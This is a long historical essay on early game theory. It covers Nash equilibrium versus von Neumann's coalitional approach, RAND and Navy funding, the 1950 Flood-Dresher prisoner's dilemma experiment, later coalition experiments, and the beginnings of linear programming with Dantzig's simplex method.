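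The objection on the train is more interesting than the remark in the office. When each firm makes 4, neither gains by changing its choice alone, but both could gain if their owners met and agreed to change together. An equilibrium analysis leaves out this possibility unless the modeller includes such a meeting in the game. Von Neumann thought that a theory of society mainly had to explain how coalitions form, so a theory that began by assuming them away must have looked to him like a step backwards.

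He also did not want a single answer. In the coalitional approach, the two firms can earn 36 together, but neither can guarantee itself any profit alone, because the other could produce 12 units and drive the price to zero. The theory allows every division of the 36. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were content to leave that choice to social custom and bargaining, and wrote in their book that the usual idea of a solution as a unique number or set of numbers was too narrow for their purposes.

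Shubik believed von Neumann held this view even more strongly than Morgenstern and thought it premature to pick out a single outcome. Albert Tucker, who supervised Nash's thesis, told Shubik that von Neumann had reacted much the same way to the Shapley value, a formula that assigns each player in a cooperative game a definite share. The Shapley value takes coalitions into account, so von Neumann's dislike of Nash's work was probably not only about coalitions.

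Giocoli points out that a guarantee was also lost. A minimax strategy guarantees a player the value of a zero-sum game, but a firm that makes 4 has no such guarantee. If its rival makes 8, the price is zero and the firm earns nothing. Making 4 is sensible only if the firm expects its rival to make 4 too.

### Nash equilibrium also allows many answers

Economists complained that the stable set permits too many outcomes, but the same is often true of Nash equilibrium. Two drivers who meet on a road are in equilibrium if both keep left and also if both keep right. The game of simultaneous demands has an equilibrium for every division of the 1, so without Nash's extra argument, equilibrium narrows down the outcome no further than the stable sets do in the three-player game.

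Nash was aware of the problem, and in the 1951 paper he reserved the word "solution" for games whose equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that if each player picks his strategy from a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium. Two-person zero-sum games always meet this condition. The drivers' game does not, because one driver keeping left while the other keeps right is not an equilibrium. Many games therefore have equilibria but no solution by Nash's definition.

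In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that custom, history or anything else that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium can lead them to play it. Myerson accepts this and concludes that economists cannot always predict an outcome from people's options and preferences alone. This is close to what von Neumann and Morgenstern said about standards of behaviour. Where a game has many equilibria, Nash's theory, like theirs, needs information about the society in which people play it.

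But Nash's theory gives a single answer for the two firms, while the coalitional theory allows any division of 36. Nash's theory also makes a proposed answer easier to test, because one can take the players one at a time and ask whether each could do better. If the answer fails this test, at least one player is making a mistake that he could correct on his own. In the theory of stable sets, by contrast, a division of money can't be judged by itself, because its status depends on the other divisions in the set.

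An economist who finds too many equilibria can also describe the situation in more detail, for example by specifying who makes the first offer or who knows the value of the object, and see which equilibria remain. The coalitional theory leaves out such details. Later theorists added stricter conditions, called refinements, to rule out more equilibria.

Game theorists were slow to take up Nash's programme. John Harsanyi recalled at the 1994 seminar that Nash's papers at first encouraged them to treat cooperative and noncooperative games as almost separate subjects, and that for some time they worked much more on cooperative games. The balance changed only between about 1970 and 1980.

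## Who paid for game theory after the war, and what did they ask for?

The US military funded much of the game theory of the late 1940s and 1950s. The Air Force paid for it through the RAND Corporation in California, and the Navy paid through Office of Naval Research contracts with universities. John Williams, who led mathematics at RAND, and Mina Rees, who led it for the Navy, had both worked for the mathematician Warren Weaver during the war.

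### Weaver's panel and military worth

In peacetime Weaver directed the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of natural science. During the war he also ran the Applied Mathematics Panel, a civilian office founded in late 1942 that did mathematical work for the armed forces. *Mathematics and War* explains that the panel's parent organisation left scientists in their universities and companies and bound them only by contract, so that the military would not control them.

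*The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* describes an early study by statisticians who worked for Weaver at Columbia University. They compared eight .50-calibre machine guns with four 20 mm cannon as armament for a fighter attacking a bomber from behind. Nobody knew how accurate the guns would be in combat or how much damage a plane could take. Experienced officers therefore agreed on ranges that almost certainly contained the true values, and the statisticians worked out the result under different assumptions. The machine guns did better under four of the five assumptions about damage, and the cannon did better under the fifth. The study could not settle the choice, but it showed the Air Force what it needed to measure.

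The method came from L. B. C. Cunningham, a British ballistics instructor. In 1937 he modelled combat as two sides firing at each other, whereas older theories of gunnery had assumed a passive target. Cunningham took each side's tactics as given, but game theory seemed to offer a way to work them out.

Weaver's most ambitious project concerned the B-29 bomber, which had gone into service without a settled doctrine for using it. He arranged flight tests in New Mexico, and experiments in California with model bombers that carried lights in place of guns. Mathematicians at Princeton were to combine all the results into a general theory of bombing. The Air Force wanted the flight tests and eventually accepted the model experiments, but Weaver reported that it was "totally (and in most cases emphatically) uninterested" in the Princeton work.

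Weaver nevertheless ended the war convinced that somebody had to do work of that kind. In his final report, he imagined a colonel who must choose a new radar bombsight to develop. The colonel ought to consider accuracy, supply, the enemy's fighters, crew training, the time left in the war, and what it would cost to get the same result another way. Weaver argued that the colonel would make a choice somehow, and would be guessing if he did not analyse the problem.

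To compare such different things, the colonel needs a single scale. Weaver called it military worth, a number for what an operation gains and loses. According to Weintraub, Weaver wrote that it was close to the economists' utility and encouraged his readers to study the numerical theory of utility in the 1944 book. Economists also took up that part of the book first. But the theory gives each person a separate scale, and an air force has many commanders, who might disagree.

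### RAND and its mathematicians

General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep civilian scientists working on military problems after the war. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) dates the planning to an October 1945 meeting between Arnold, one of his scientific consultants and three men from the Douglas Aircraft Company. By March 1946 Project RAND was running as a separate division of Douglas. Its contract required it to carry out a continuing programme of research and give the Air Force "independent objective analyses". In less than two years it had more than two hundred professional staff.

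Douglas also sold aircraft to the Air Force, and its managers came to think that housing the Air Force's advisers was hurting the company's chances of winning contracts. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together provided $1 million in operating capital, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable. The Air Force still paid for most of RAND's research.

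From the start RAND had a section for the evaluation of military worth, and John Williams, Olaf Helmer and Edwin Paxson, all veterans of Weaver's panel, joined it. In December 1946 Williams and Helmer met several consultants, including Weaver, to decide what the section should do. Samuel Wilks, a Princeton mathematician, wanted to stay close to data on weapons, targets and countermeasures, because he thought results would become less reliable with every step away from that data. Helmer wanted to study how people make decisions under uncertainty and to develop methods for making such decisions. The group chose a plan closer to Helmer's, which left more room for game theory.

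The section soon split into departments of mathematics, economics and social science. Williams headed mathematics and pushed his staff towards the parts of game theory that might help with a theory of air warfare. Takami (2019), in *The Role of the Cowles Commission and RAND Corporation*, adds that von Neumann strongly influenced the research agenda, and that Albert Tucker of Princeton worked on game theory at RAND with his students John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and David Gale. Mathematicians could take part without leaving their universities. Richard Bellman spent four summers at RAND before he joined full-time in 1952.

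Game theory was a small expense for the Air Force. In the first half of 1949, RAND's mathematics department received 12 per cent of the research budget, compared with 29 per cent for missiles, and game theory was only one of the department's subjects.

### When to fire

Williams's mathematicians studied duels between aircraft, and then duels in general. In the simplest version, two shooters walk towards each other with one bullet each. Each shooter's chance of hitting rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 when they meet. Both hear every shot, so if one fires and misses, the other can wait until he cannot miss. A shooter scores 1 if only his opponent is hit, −1 if only he is hit, and 0 if both are hit.

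Suppose a shooter fires first, when his accuracy is x. He wins with probability x and otherwise loses, so his expected score is x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1. If he lets his opponent fire first at accuracy y, he loses with probability y and otherwise wins, so his expected score is 1 − 2y. It is therefore a mistake to fire first before accuracy reaches 1/2, or to let the opponent fire first after that.

A shooter who plans to fire exactly halfway can guarantee himself an expected score of at least 0. If his opponent fires earlier, his expected score is above 0. If his opponent waits longer, it is 2 × ½ − 1 = 0. If both fire together, each is equally likely to be the only survivor, so it is again 0. His opponent can hold him to 0 with the same plan, so the value of the game is 0 and neither of them needs to randomise.

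The argument also works for shooters of different skill. If their accuracies at some moment are p and q, the first shooter wins with probability p by firing first and with probability 1 − q by letting the other fire first. The same reasoning applies to the other shooter, so both should wait while p + q is below 1 and fire when it reaches 1. For example, let one accuracy be t and the other t², where t goes from 0 to 1 as they approach. Both should fire at t = 0.62, when their accuracies are 0.62 and 0.38. The better shot's expected score is then 0.24. The poorer shot would like to get closer, but he gains nothing by waiting because the better shot will fire.

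If the guns are silent, a shooter cannot tell whether his opponent has already fired and missed. Firing halfway is then no longer safe, even between equals, because an opponent who expects it can fire just before and score about ¼ on average. The solution is a mixed strategy in which each shooter waits until his accuracy reaches 1/3 and then picks the moment at random, with probability density 1/(4x³) at accuracy x. Against this strategy, the opponent's expected score is 0 whenever he fires from that point on. Half the time the shooter fires before his accuracy reaches 0.45, so he tends to shoot earlier than he would if the guns were noisy.

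The better shot could represent a fighter and the poorer shot a bomber. The Air Force could hope to learn from such a model when the bomber's gunner should open fire and how much a better gun or sight would be worth. For example, a sight that raised the bomber's accuracy from t² to t would raise its expected score from −0.24 to 0.

Deciding when to fire and deciding whether to buy the sight require different information. Suppose that losing the bomber is five times as bad as losing the fighter, and that the losses are added if both go down. The moment to fire is still when the accuracies add up to 1, so a planner can find it from accuracy data alone. But the sight is now worth three times as much, measured in fighters. To decide whether to buy it, the planner has to know how much a bomber matters compared with a fighter, and military worth was supposed to supply that kind of number.

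RAND's mathematicians moved from duels to pursuit games, in which a fighter chases a bomber or one submarine hunts another. They also studied three-person duels, which have much less to do with aerial gunnery. Weintraub reports Erickson's view that many of RAND's papers still reflected Weaver's programme, but that the mathematicians' own interests increasingly shaped the work.

### The Navy and Princeton

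Congress created the Office of Naval Research in 1946 so that scientists could keep contributing to defence in peacetime. Rees, who had been Weaver's executive assistant on the panel, went to Washington that year to set up the Office's mathematics programme. RAND hired its own researchers, but Rees mostly supported people who stayed at their universities.

By 1948 the office was judging proposals partly on the training they would give young men, the university's record in the subject, and the research's possible effect on the Navy's present and future needs. A committee of the civilian National Research Council reviewed the proposals in pure mathematics. A Princeton project with many promising students was well placed under these rules, even if nobody could name a specific naval use for its research.

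Rees brought in Tucker, along with his Princeton colleague Solomon Lefschetz and Lefschetz's former student Bellman. From 1948 Tucker ran a Navy project on games and linear programming, two subjects that share much of their mathematics. Gale, Nash, Shapley, Harold Kuhn, John Isbell and Martin Shubik belonged to his seminar, which Erickson regards as the institutional centre for the new generation of game theorists.

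The project's most lasting product was *Contributions to the Theory of Games*, four volumes of papers that Princeton University Press published between 1950 and 1959. Kuhn and Tucker edited the first two. The second, from 1953, contains Shapley's paper on his value, the formula that von Neumann disliked, and Kuhn's general treatment of games in extensive form, neither of which is about a weapon.

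Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, suggests why the services were willing to pay for such general work. During the war, Weaver's mathematicians had worked on particular gunsights and alloys because the results had to arrive in time to be used. The Cold War had no obvious end, so a patron could wait for results. The Navy also paid for research with a more immediate purpose, including Arrow, Harris and Marschak's study of inventories, which it wanted for managing spare parts.

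### Who paid for which result

The acknowledgements in the main papers from 1949 to 1953 roughly show who paid for what. In both of his papers on equilibrium, Nash thanked the Atomic Energy Commission for its support. The first reached its journal in November 1949, before his first summer at RAND, which Sylvia Nasar's biography dates to 1950. RAND therefore did not pay for the idea that eventually made game theory useful to economists. The money came from the government, but not from either of the bodies that had a programme in game theory.

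RAND supported Nash's 1953 paper on two-person cooperative games, which contains his game of simultaneous demands, and had issued an earlier version in August 1950. But Nash had begun this work as an undergraduate, so RAND was paying him to continue it. Shapley acknowledged that RAND partly sponsored his paper on the Shapley value. Gale, Kuhn and Tucker credited Navy contracts for their 1951 paper on the connection between linear programming and zero-sum games.

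These lines show who was paying a researcher at the time, but not who else made the work possible. Nash did not thank the Navy in his papers on equilibrium, but his thesis supervisor, Tucker, was running a Navy project, and Gale, who suggested Kakutani's theorem to him, worked on that project. The same small group also moved between Princeton and RAND, so dividing their results between the Navy and RAND is partly arbitrary.

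### How closely the patrons steered

RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, insisted on its independence. *Early RAND* (Digby 2001) reprints the recollections of Ed Barlow, an engineer there from 1948 to 1960. Barlow recalled that Collbohm believed the Air Force should not choose RAND's topics, set its deadlines or tell it what to conclude. Researchers could pick their own subjects even when Collbohm disapproved.

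The account comes from former employees writing for an alumni bulletin, who may remember their old president kindly, but an Air Force memo from 1962 supports it. When the secretary of the Air Force tried to restrain RAND, Collbohm threatened to close it down. The secretary's deputy reported that he had agreed to RAND's terms "with a gun at our head".

Collbohm was just as firm that RAND should have only one client. When Barlow told him in 1960 that he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on something else, Collbohm said he could, but there would be no money to pay him. Mathematicians at RAND could choose which theorems to work on, but RAND existed to study air war, and this probably explains the duels better than any instruction from a general.

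The Navy had more say at the start, because it chose which projects to support with its own needs in mind. Once Tucker had his contract, he and his students worked in a university mathematics department, where no one was doing military planning, so they had more distance from their patron's problems than Williams's staff had.

RAND's and the Navy's programmes differed only in degree. While visiting RAND in the summer of 1948, Arrow conceived his theory of social choice, which concerns how a group can combine its members' preferences into a single ranking. The Navy was paying for research on spare parts. In both programmes, a mathematician trained in Weaver's office acted as an intermediary between the officers and the researchers, so officers seldom had to judge game theory for themselves.

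In the early 1950s the Ford Foundation became a patron with different aims. It gave RAND a couple of million dollars for the behavioural sciences. Its grants, which began in 1953, brought game theorists into contact with researchers in other fields, especially at Chicago and Michigan. The foundation also paid for conferences and summer training sessions to encourage psychologists and economists to adopt and test theories like game theory.

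## What happened when RAND tested the theory on people?

In January 1950, two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, asked two colleagues to play a small game a hundred times for pennies. A journal had received John Nash's note on equilibrium two months earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people who could not make binding agreements would learn to play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing his strategy alone.

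*Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners Dilemma* (Truth on the Market, 2008) names the players as the economist Armen Alchian and John Williams, who ran RAND's mathematics department and pushed his staff towards game theory.

### A hundred rounds for pennies

The table shows what each player earned in a round, in cents, with Alchian's payoff first. The labels "cooperate" and "defect" came later. Alchian chose a row and Williams chose a column, and they could communicate only their choices.

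| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Alchian earns more by defecting whatever Williams does. He gets 1 cent instead of ½ if Williams cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if Williams defects. Williams also earns more by defecting. He gets 2 cents instead of 1 if Alchian cooperates, and ½ instead of −1 if Alchian defects. The only equilibrium of a single round is therefore for both to defect, although each would earn half a cent more if both cooperated.

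Two players who know their game will end after a hundred rounds should still defect in every round. Nobody can reward or punish a choice made in round 100, so both should defect then. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they should defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first, and game theorists call it backward induction.

Alchian and Williams did not play like that. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reports that Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65. Constant defection would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents, while constant cooperation would have earned Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar. According to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a student project, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. The only combination of outcomes that fits both the counts and the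 earnings is 60 rounds in which both cooperated, 14 in which both defected, 18 in which only Alchian defected, and 8 in which only Williams defected.

The players also wrote comments during the game. Alchian at first expected both of them to defect, while Williams saw early on that cooperation would pay and tried to bring it about. They were cooperating after about ten rounds, but Alchian still defected now and then because he disliked earning less than Williams. Williams usually punished him in the next round. He wrote "The stinker" after one defection and "He can't stand success" elsewhere. They both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian then defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

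Alchian's grievance depended on comparing total earnings. Constant cooperation would have paid Williams twice as much as Alchian, but it would also have given each of them 50 cents more than constant defection, the equilibrium, so they would have split the gains evenly. In the actual session, Alchian finished 40 cents above his equilibrium earnings and Williams only 15 cents above his.

### Nash's objection

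Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people do not tend to choose equilibrium strategies. They thought that splitting the difference would better explain behaviour in such games. They showed Nash a draft and printed his reply in their report.

Nash objected that Alchian and Williams had played one large game with many moves, not a hundred separate games, because each could see what the other had done and respond to it. A strategy in the large game is a complete plan that includes those responses. Nash granted that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium of this game, but he pointed to another pair of plans, in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Game theorists now call this plan the grim strategy.

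Nash described the pair as "very nearly at equilibrium", and the payoffs support this. If Williams plays the grim strategy, Alchian does best by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, which raises his total from 50 cents to 50½ cents. Williams can raise his total from $1.00 to $1.01 in the same way.

The pair of strategies can be an exact equilibrium if nobody knows when the game will end. Let d be the probability of another round after each one. Alchian expects ½/(1 − d) cents from continued cooperation. If he defects, he gets 1 cent at once and nothing afterwards, so cooperation is at least as good when d is ½ or more. Williams needs d to be at least ⅔, because he gets 2 cents from defecting and still earns half a cent in each later round.

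Nash thought that nobody could properly reason backwards through a hundred rounds, so he expected people to play roughly as they would in a game with no known end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". This describes the last eighteen rounds very well, but he wrote it after seeing the results. He was surprised by how much money the players had wasted and remarked that "one would have thought them more rational".

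Nash's objection was a good one, but it conceded a lot. The exact equilibrium of the game that Alchian and Williams played had failed to predict what they did, and Nash explained the failure by the limits of human reasoning, which his theory did not cover. The open-ended game he proposed instead is also much harder to test. Constant defection is an equilibrium of that game too, so the theory is compatible both with players who always cooperate and with players who never do.

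Nash proposed a better experiment, in which players would keep changing opponents and learn nothing about earlier choices until all the trials were over. Flood and Dresher thanked him for his comments but kept their interpretation. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that Nash's few sentences contain several ideas that later became important in game theory, including the difference between games with a known end and games with an unknown end.

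Barkley Rosser wrote on the blog Marginal Revolution that the players' behaviour upset Nash so much that he turned away from game theory, a story Econlib (2013) reprinted. It is probably wrong. Rosser places Nash at RAND during the experiment, but Nash did not go there until that summer, and two years later he was helping to run experiments himself.

### Tucker's prisoners

In May 1950 Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis supervisor, made up a story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. In its usual form, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells and invite each to confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner gets a long sentence. If both confess, both get a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, both get a light one. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever his partner does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they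 both confess.

Most accounts say Tucker also named the game. In the 1980s, Rasmusen asked Lloyd Shapley about the game's origin. Shapley sent him to Tucker, who told him about the notes he had handed out at Stanford, titled "A Two-Person Dilemma" (Rasmusen 2005). The phrase "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

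The mathematics was not new in 1950. If the two competing firms from earlier can make only 3 or 4 units each, they face the same dilemma. Each earns more by making 4 whatever its rival does, but both earn more if both make 3 than if both make 4. Nash's thesis included a game with this structure as one of six examples and drew no special attention to it. Howard Raiffa, who was interested in the game at about the same time, ran informal trials in which people did not behave as backward induction requires, whether or not they had learned the theory. He apparently mentioned the finding in a 1951 report to the Office of Naval Research, but seems to have left it out of the versions he published more widely.

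The book's early readers had complained that the theory allowed too many answers, but the dilemma exposed a different weakness. Here the theory gave exactly one answer, and the players would both have been better off ignoring it. Stanford quotes William Poundstone's history of the game, in which Flood and Dresher say they had hoped that somebody would resolve the dilemma with a better theory of games that are not zero-sum. Nobody did. Flood and Dresher had set out to test the theory, but their lasting contribution was to give it a model problem that almost anyone could learn and adapt, because the game fits in a two-by-two table and comes with a memorable story. More than a thousand articles about it appeared in the 1960s and 1970s.

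### Used cars and learning

Flood reported Alchian and Williams's session in a 1952 RAND report, but it did not appear in a journal until 1958, as part of *Some Experimental Games*. The article covers six experiments and analyses, several of them about bargaining.

One of Flood's examples is the sale of a used car. Suppose a seller could get $400 from a dealer, and a buyer would have to pay a dealer $600 for the same car. Both gain from any price in between, and the theory in the 1944 book doesn't determine which price they will choose. Flood's split-the-difference rule gives $500. He judged that the rule worked satisfactorily in his experiments.

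This result counts less against Nash than it might seem, because his bargaining formula gives the same price as Flood's rule if both people value each extra dollar equally. The formula maximises the product of the two gains, which is (p − 400)(600 − p) for a price p and is largest at p = 500. An even split in the laboratory therefore cannot show whether the rule or the formula is right.

Another of Flood's findings also gave equilibrium some support. When people played the same game repeatedly, they tended to start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one. They made more mistakes when payoffs were hard to work out. Flood also calculated a fair division of five parcels among five people who valued them differently, and considered how coalitions would affect it.

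Flood became interested in how people learn, which equilibrium theory leaves out. For the experiments in *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments*, he borrowed a model that psychologists had developed to explain the behaviour of rats and applied it to games in which players can improve their strategy while playing. *The Influence of Environmental Non-Stationarity in a Sequential Decision-Making Experiment* reports another set of pilot experiments, in which people who believed that their situation might change spent more time trying the poorer options, even though it never did change. This is reasonable for someone who has to discover the payoffs, but a player in von Neumann's or Nash's theory knows them from the start.

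### Coalitions in the laboratory

In 1952 Nash and three other mathematicians, Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor and Evar Nering, tested the theory of games with more than two players. They presented the work that year at a conference on experiments in decision-making. The Ford Foundation and the University of Michigan sponsored the conference, and the organisers held it in Santa Monica so that RAND's game theorists could attend. The paper came out in 1954.

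The experiment was small and used several games. Players took home money in proportion to what they won. In some of the games, the experimenters hid the players' identities from one another and let them bid, accept, decline or make a counter-offer only in a few prescribed ways.

They imposed these rules for the sake of the theory. Nash had proposed in 1951 treating negotiations as moves in a larger noncooperative game. But real people can say anything to one another in any order, and nobody could write down a game that large, let alone solve it. The four mathematicians wrote that it seemed desirable to "restrict and severely formalize" the negotiations enough to make a meaningful theory possible. A good fit under such rules would have been evidence for the theory, but they would have learned little from it about how people bargain without those restrictions.

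Roth describes the experimental support for the various game-theoretic hypotheses as mixed. The clearest regularity was that players in identical positions often agreed to share equally, which people could have expected without game theory.

Equal shares are hard to interpret. In the three-player game where any two can take the whole prize, the most appealing stable set is the one in which two players join up and take half each, but two people who simply think equal sharing is fair will do the same. The experimenters therefore advised their successors to use unsymmetrical games, in which there is "no obviously fair method" of deciding the outcome.

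Nash and his colleagues also advised against keeping the same players together, because people tend to treat a run of games as a single, more complicated game. Nash had made the same objection to Flood and Dresher, and his group had now met the problem in their own laboratory.

In 1957, Thomas Schelling offered another explanation of equal shares, which was that people might choose the number they expect the other person to think of. He asked 40 people to imagine playing Nash's game of simultaneous demands with a partner for $100. Every division is an equilibrium of this game, but 36 of the 40 claimed $50, though they might have been trying to be fair.

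Schelling's second problem, unlike the first, had no fair answer. Three people, labelled A, B and C, each had to write the three letters in some order. If all three orders matched, the person whose letter came first would get $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Alphabetical order favours A, but 9 of 12 A's, 10 of 12 B's and 14 of 16 C's chose it. No money was at stake in either problem, so the C's lost none by choosing it. Still, the answers show that people can settle on one of many equilibria by using something as incidental as the alphabet, which is not in the table of payoffs.

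### Were the experimenters disillusioned?

The best-known account of how the coalition experiments ended is in Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash. In a passage quoted in *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015), she writes that the results undermined whatever confidence the experimenters still had in game theory. She says Milnor in particular lost interest in mathematical models of social behaviour, although he remained a consultant to RAND for another decade.

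The 1954 paper closes with advice about unsymmetrical games and changing partners, which suggests the researchers thought better experiments were worth doing. Nasar may still be right that they were disillusioned, since researchers can publish sensible advice and then leave the field, but the evidence for this comes from her account, not the paper.

In an essay he wrote after Nash won the Nobel Prize in 1994, Milnor pointed out that players are seldom completely rational and seldom know exactly what the others want. He thought numerical utility was quite a reasonable standard for how people ought to choose, but perhaps not a realistic description of how they do. He wrote that no simple mathematical theory could give a complete answer, because the psychology of the players and the way they interact may be crucial. Most game theorists would probably accept this today.

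### How much could so few players show?

One pair of players is enough to refute the claim that people always play the equilibrium, provided they understood the game and wanted the money, but not to show how often people cooperate or why. Alchian and Williams worked in the same building and would meet again after round 100. They might have cooperated because they valued the relationship, because each hoped to encourage the other to cooperate, or because neither cared much about a few pennies.

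Playing for pennies may have affected the RAND results. In bargaining experiments published in 1960, Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker found that pairs came closer to the most profitable quantity when missing it lost them more money. Siegel and Fouraker also kept their subjects anonymous so that friendship and embarrassment would not affect the bargaining.

By then RAND had evidence that an experiment's design could change how much people cooperated. Luce and Raiffa had conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if they played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Several experimenters then found little cooperation and concluded that the conjecture had no support. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found much more cooperation and attributed the disagreement mainly to differences in method between economists and psychologists. Flood and Dresher's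 finding that people can sustain cooperation has held up in many later experiments, as Roth notes, but the rate of cooperation varies among them.

### The record since then

Experimental games became a large field, and by 1972 one bibliography listed about a thousand items, according to Guyer and Rapoport in *2 × 2 games played once*. Equilibrium has predicted play better in some of these games than it did at RAND. In *Some Experimental Non-Zero Sum Games with Lack of Information About the Rules*, a class of Yale seniors played six simple games, and a comparison of four solution concepts favoured noncooperative equilibrium. In some games whose only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, the theory predicts the average frequency of each move well but not the sequence of moves, because players' choices go round in cycles.

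Coalition theory has had successes too. The core of a game is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members. *An Experimental Test of the Core* (Berl, McKelvey and colleagues, 1976) reports seventeen experiments in which three or five people chose a policy by majority rule and were paid according to the result. Where a core existed, the results strongly supported it as a prediction. This success does not extend to the example with which the 1944 book began its theory of coalitions, in which three players divide a prize. That game has no core, because some pair can always improve on any division.

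The prisoner's dilemma remains the standard example of the theory failing to predict behavior. Some people cooperate even when they play only once, so the hope of future rewards cannot fully explain cooperation. In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) compared single games with repeated games of a fixed length to separate altruism from the wish to build a reputation.

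More recent experimenters have tried keeping equilibrium reasoning while changing the assumptions about what people want. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) assumed that some people are willing to cooperate if their opponent is likely enough to do the same. Under that assumption, players in a prisoner's dilemma played twice do better by starting with small stakes and leaving the larger ones for the second round. Players who could choose the stakes moved towards this pattern. They were reasoning strategically about opponents, some of whom cared about more than money.

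A player can also depart from the equilibrium because he is unsure what his opponent will do. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed that doubt by having people play against robots that they knew would follow the grim strategy from Nash's comment. The experimenters varied the probability of another round so that cooperation was only sometimes worthwhile. This let them distinguish people who played optimally from those who leaned towards or against cooperation regardless of the payoff, and from those who made strategic mistakes. Flood and Dresher could not make these distinctions with one pair of colleagues playing a hundred rounds.

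## Why did linear programming succeed sooner than game theory?

While RAND's mathematicians were finding that people did not always play the equilibrium, linear programming was about to find users outside the military. The Air Force had paid for this subject too. Linear programming means finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity, such as a cost, when the quantity and the limits on it are all linear, so no squares or products of the unknowns appear. It dates from 1947, three years after the book on games, and oil companies became interested in it in about 1952, when few economists were using game theory.

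### Planning without an objective

George Dantzig (1914–2005) spent the war in the Pentagon, where he became an expert on planning with desk calculators. In 1946 he wanted a university post, but Berkeley offered him $1,400 a year and the Air Force offered $5,900, according to his later colleague Saul Gass in INFORMS's *Air Force Salutes Project SCOOP* (2007). His task was to mechanise the planning of deployment, training and supply. In an interview, INFORMS's *George Dantzig*, he recalled that the Pentagon had done this planning entirely by hand. The military called such a plan a program, which gave linear programming its name. In 1948 his group became Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs).

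Planners at the time followed ground rules from their superiors instead of stating an overall goal and looking for the best way to reach it, because they had no means of comparing all the possible plans. Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, gives the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to do it, too many for any computer to check one by one.

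In June 1947 Dantzig formulated a model with an explicit objective. The planner chooses how much of each activity to carry out in order to minimise or maximise a linear total, and each activity uses and produces things in fixed proportions. Dantzig assumed that economists could already solve such problems, since they studied the allocation of scarce resources. That month he visited Tjalling Koopmans at the Cowles Commission. Koopmans was excited by the model but had no method for solving it, so Dantzig devised one himself in August and called it the simplex method.

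### The simplex method on a small diet

Suppose beans and milk each cost $1 a portion. A portion of beans contains 4 units of protein and 1 of calcium, and a portion of milk contains 1 of protein and 3 of calcium. Somebody needs at least 1 unit of each nutrient a day. If x₁ is the amount of beans and x₂ the amount of milk, the cheapest adequate diet is the solution to this problem:

minimise x₁ + x₂, subject to 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1, with neither amount negative.

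On a graph, the adequate diets fill a region with straight edges. Cost changes at a constant rate along each edge, so one of the corners must be cheapest. The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving along edges to cheaper corners until no edge leads to a cheaper one.

One corner is beans alone, where one portion supplies just enough calcium and costs $1. If the calcium stays at 1 unit, each portion of milk replaces three of beans and saves $2, so the method keeps swapping until the protein also falls to 1 unit. This happens at 2/11 of a portion of beans and 3/11 of milk, which together cost 5/11 of a dollar, or about 45 cents. Beyond this corner, protein is the limit, and replacing a portion of beans would take four of milk. That would raise the cost, so the method stops.

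A problem with many foods has too many corners to list, but the method usually visits only a few. Dantzig at first rejected the idea because running around the outside edges "seemed so unpromising", as he wrote in *Linear Programming*.

### The dual problem and von Neumann's lecture

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. For example, a shop might sell pure protein at y₁ dollars a unit and pure calcium at y₂. Nobody will pay more for the nutrients in a portion of food than the food costs, so 4y₁ + y₂ and y₁ + 3y₂ can each be at most 1. The shop sets its prices within those limits to maximize y₁ + y₂, the total price of one unit of each.

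The shop cannot charge more for that daily requirement than an adequate diet costs, because the diet contains at least as much of both nutrients and each food costs at least as much as its nutrients would at the shop. By the duality theorem, the highest total price the shop can charge equals the lowest cost of an adequate diet. Here the shop's best prices are 2/11 for protein and 3/11 for calcium, which again add up to 5/11.

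The dual lets anyone check an answer quickly, without repeating the search. If a diet and a set of permitted prices have the same total, no cheaper diet exists. The prices also show what each requirement costs. If the person needed 0.11 units more protein, the cheapest diet would cost 2 cents more.

Dantzig learned about duality from John von Neumann, whom he first met in Princeton on 3 October 1947. By Dantzig's account, von Neumann told him to get to the point, so he put the linear programming problem on the blackboard in under a minute. Von Neumann said "Oh that!" and lectured on its theory for an hour and a half. He said he had just finished a book on games with Oskar Morgenstern and conjectured that Dantzig's problem was equivalent to the problem of solving games.

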